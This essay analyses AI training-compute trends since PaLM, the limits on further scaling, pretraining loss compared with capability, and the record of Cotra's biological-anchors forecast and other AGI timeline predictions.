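PaLM, from April 2022, took 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or 2.5 billion petaFLOP. The projection for a later date is:

computation = 2.5 × 10^24 × 2^(months since April 2022 / doubling time)

| Doubling time | July 2025 (39 months) | December 2026 (56 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 4 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^26 |
| 6 months | 2.3 × 10^26 | 1.6 × 10^27 |
| 5.2 months | 4.5 × 10^26 | 4.4 × 10^27 |

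Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. That is 200 times as much as PaLM and implies a doubling time of 5.1 months. If the true figure were half that estimate, the doubling time would still be only 5.9 months. Roser's six-month doubling time was therefore a good guide to the largest training runs, and the slower trend greatly underestimated them.

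Two models are too few for a strong test, but a broader test gives nearly the same result. The last row of the table uses the growth rate that Epoch AI reported in November 2026 for leading language models since 2020, a doubling every 5.2 months, or fivefold growth a year.

Developers seldom publish the figures, so it is harder to tell whether the largest runs have kept to this rate since Grok 4. Anthropic's models have fallen well below it. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many far less. These included models that advanced the frontier of AI capabilities, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. Even the ten-month trend would have given slightly more than 10^26 FLOP by December.

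Anthropic had plenty of computing power. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 70 million hours on an H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip, at 40% of full speed. At an assumed $3 an hour, that is about $200 million, or 2% of the quarter's spending. The rest pays for experiments, answering users and other models. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final training run of each system, so a chart like Roser's now leaves out most of the computation that AI companies buy.

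### Signs of strain

A developer can enlarge a training run with more chips, better chips or more time. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023 but has grown 2.5-fold a year since then. If the computation used in the largest runs grows fivefold a year, their share of the new chips must double annually. At that rate, a run that used 1% of the new chips would need all of them within seven years.

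The largest known data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. Running at 40% of full speed for 100 days, it could perform about 5 × 10^27 operations, so a training run large enough to match the trend of doubling every 5.2 months was still physically possible at the end of 2026. Staying on the trend after that looks harder. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, about 2.5 times the capacity of Colossus 2, but the trend would require more than five times as much computation by then. Developers could make up the difference by linking several sites or training for longer.

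Training for longer helps only up to a point, because a developer who starts early commits to older chips and methods. Assume that the training a dollar can buy grows by a factor of G each year and that the model is due on a fixed date. The amount of training in a run of T years is then proportional to T × G^(−T), which is greatest when T = 1/ln G. Epoch finds that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year. If better algorithms also triple the value of each operation every year, G is about 4.5 and the best length is eight months. Outside estimates for the largest runs are usually three to four months, according to *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. Runs could therefore do little more than double in length before reaching eight months.

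Training costs, which are rising 3.5-fold a year, are another constraint. Epoch still expects the trends to continue through 2030, which is consistent with the slowdown forecast for the early 2030s in Roser's endnote.

### Why computation is not capability

Computation is one of three basic inputs to AI, along with data and algorithms. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* defines algorithmic progress as improvements that reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of performance. Two models with the same training computation can therefore differ greatly in ability, especially if developers trained them years apart.

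Pretraining loss shows the combined effect of the three inputs on one skill. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". After the first three words, the model gives some probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average, over many such predictions, of

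−ln(probability given to the correct token)

A probability of one half gives 0.69, a quarter gives 1.39, and certainty gives zero, so a lower loss means better prediction.

Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), an analysis for METR, fits two straight lines to these data. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. This means the typical probability that a model gave to the correct token rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish summary of METR's work, gives a range of four to ten for the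 factor of seven, depending on how one fits the trend.

A forecaster who had watched only pretraining loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to 2025, when the loss stayed nearly flat before its recent drop. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses although nearly three years separated them. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two models with about the same loss, GPT-4o and o3, and GPT-4o scored 127 on capability while o3 scored 149. Much of that gain came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining and so, as Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, does not affect pretraining loss.

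The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the drop in 2026 reflects a flaw in the measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small. The post by gw offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Anthropic's data give this some support. Its models' loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but the change is less clear, partly because the earlier decline had been steadier.

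METR found no matching break in the broad capability indexes. Three of its researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use a longer answer or chain of reasoning, which can raise test scores without much change in loss. Raschka would like to see the losses plotted against training computation instead of dates. Without that chart, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the drop in loss came from larger runs and how much from better methods.

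### How Cotra arrived at 2040

Cotra's forecast, known as biological anchors, turns the growth of computation into a date. She published it in 2020, when she worked for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Our World in Data describes the method in Roser's article on timelines. It has five steps:

1. Estimate how many operations the human brain performs each second. Cotra called the very idea "conceptually fraught and empirically murky".
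2. Estimate the computation needed to train a transformative system with the methods of 2020. One hypothesis, the lifetime anchor, counts everything a brain computes up to the age of about 32. Others assume much more training, and one counts the brains of all animals throughout evolution. Cotra combined them in a weighted average.
3. Lower the requirement each year as algorithms improve.
4. Estimate the largest run a developer could afford, by multiplying the budget by the operations a dollar buys. Both grow over time.
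5. Find the date when the affordable amount reaches the requirement. Because the requirement is a range of possibilities, the answer is a probability for each year.

The second step is very difficult, as a rough calculation shows. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it performs about 10^24 in 32 years. PaLM's training had already passed that total when Roser wrote, and Grok 4's later used 500 times as much. PaLM was still much less capable than a 32-year-old adult, so using as much computation as the brain is not enough to give a system the brain's abilities. Roser's short account of the forecast in the essay suggests that it is enough.

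Cotra's central estimate in 2020 was a 50% chance by 2050. Her most aggressive plausible scenario gave 2040, and her most conservative one gave 2090. Two years later she moved her median to 2040, the date in Roser's essay.

### Which assumptions held

Scott Alexander reviewed the forecast in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* on Astral Codex Ten, drawing on an earlier assessment by John Crox. Cotra had come close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would become cheaper, so she had more or less foreseen the boom in data centres. She had not accounted for training runs getting longer. Her large mistake was in the third step, where she expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year. On Epoch's figures, they became three times as efficient each year.

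Cotra based her rate mainly on one study of image recognition, which measured how much less computation later systems needed to match a program from 2012. Progress on this easy task had already slowed. She then lowered the rate further because she doubted that gains on narrow tests would carry over to a transformative system. She also said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

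The error compounds every year. Altogether, Cotra's assumptions made the effective computation for training grow 3.6-fold a year, while the later data gave 10.7-fold. The time needed to close a gap is

years = log(gap) / log(yearly growth)

Closing a gap of twelve powers of ten, roughly the one Alexander has in mind, would take about 22 years from 2020 at the slower rate and about 12 at the faster rate. When Crox put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 update of Cotra's model, the forecast date moved from 2043 to 2030.

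Alexander treats this as a success for a method with one wrong number, which is a little generous. The new date matches what many people in the field now expect, but their expectations are not evidence that the anchors are right. No one has built a transformative system, so the requirement in the second step remains untested. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research made the more practical criticism that Cotra used single values for central quantities when she should have used ranges. This made the forecast too confident, and it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those now commonly predicted.

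Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the whole approach. He expected a new discovery to make the calculation irrelevant, much as nobody in 1900 could have built a working aeroplane by spending more on existing methods. Alexander replies that no such discovery has come. The reasoning models of 2024 changed the pace, but they built on the same kind of system, and progress has stayed fairly smooth. Yudkowsky had also argued that the date would fall before 2050 either because existing methods would succeed quickly or because researchers would find better ones. That argument looks stronger now than it did in 2020.

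### Other forecasts and their record

The other forecasts in Roser's companion article concern different AI systems from those in Cotra's forecast. Half of the surveyed experts gave a date before 2061, and the Metaculus forecasters gave 2040. Four months earlier, the Metaculus date had been 2058. Because it moved 18 years in four months, the Metaculus forecast is weak support for any particular year.

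Katja Grace and colleagues repeated their survey in late 2023 with 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reported that the forecast date for a 50% chance of human-level machines had moved to 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the previous survey. The date for a 50% chance of full automation of all occupations was much later, at 2116.

More recent forecasts give much earlier dates. Alexander places the dates now under discussion between the late 2020s and the 2040s. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expected a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities within two to three years. His forecast covers human-level AI but not how fast the economy would grow.

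Such forecasts have mostly been too cautious lately. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of predictions. The public and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record on other questions, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Todd also underestimated progress, predicting that models would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of the year, when they had already reached 94% by September.

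These results are a reason to take early dates more seriously, but they come from a short period and from questions about test scores and sales. Cotra's definition requires the world economy to grow by 20% to 30% a year, fast enough to double in about three or four years. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% with the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money is spent on imports, which limits the gain. These increases in the size of one country's economy come from investment in AI and higher share prices. Growth on Cotra's scale would have to come from the work that AI does, and Furman calls the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large".
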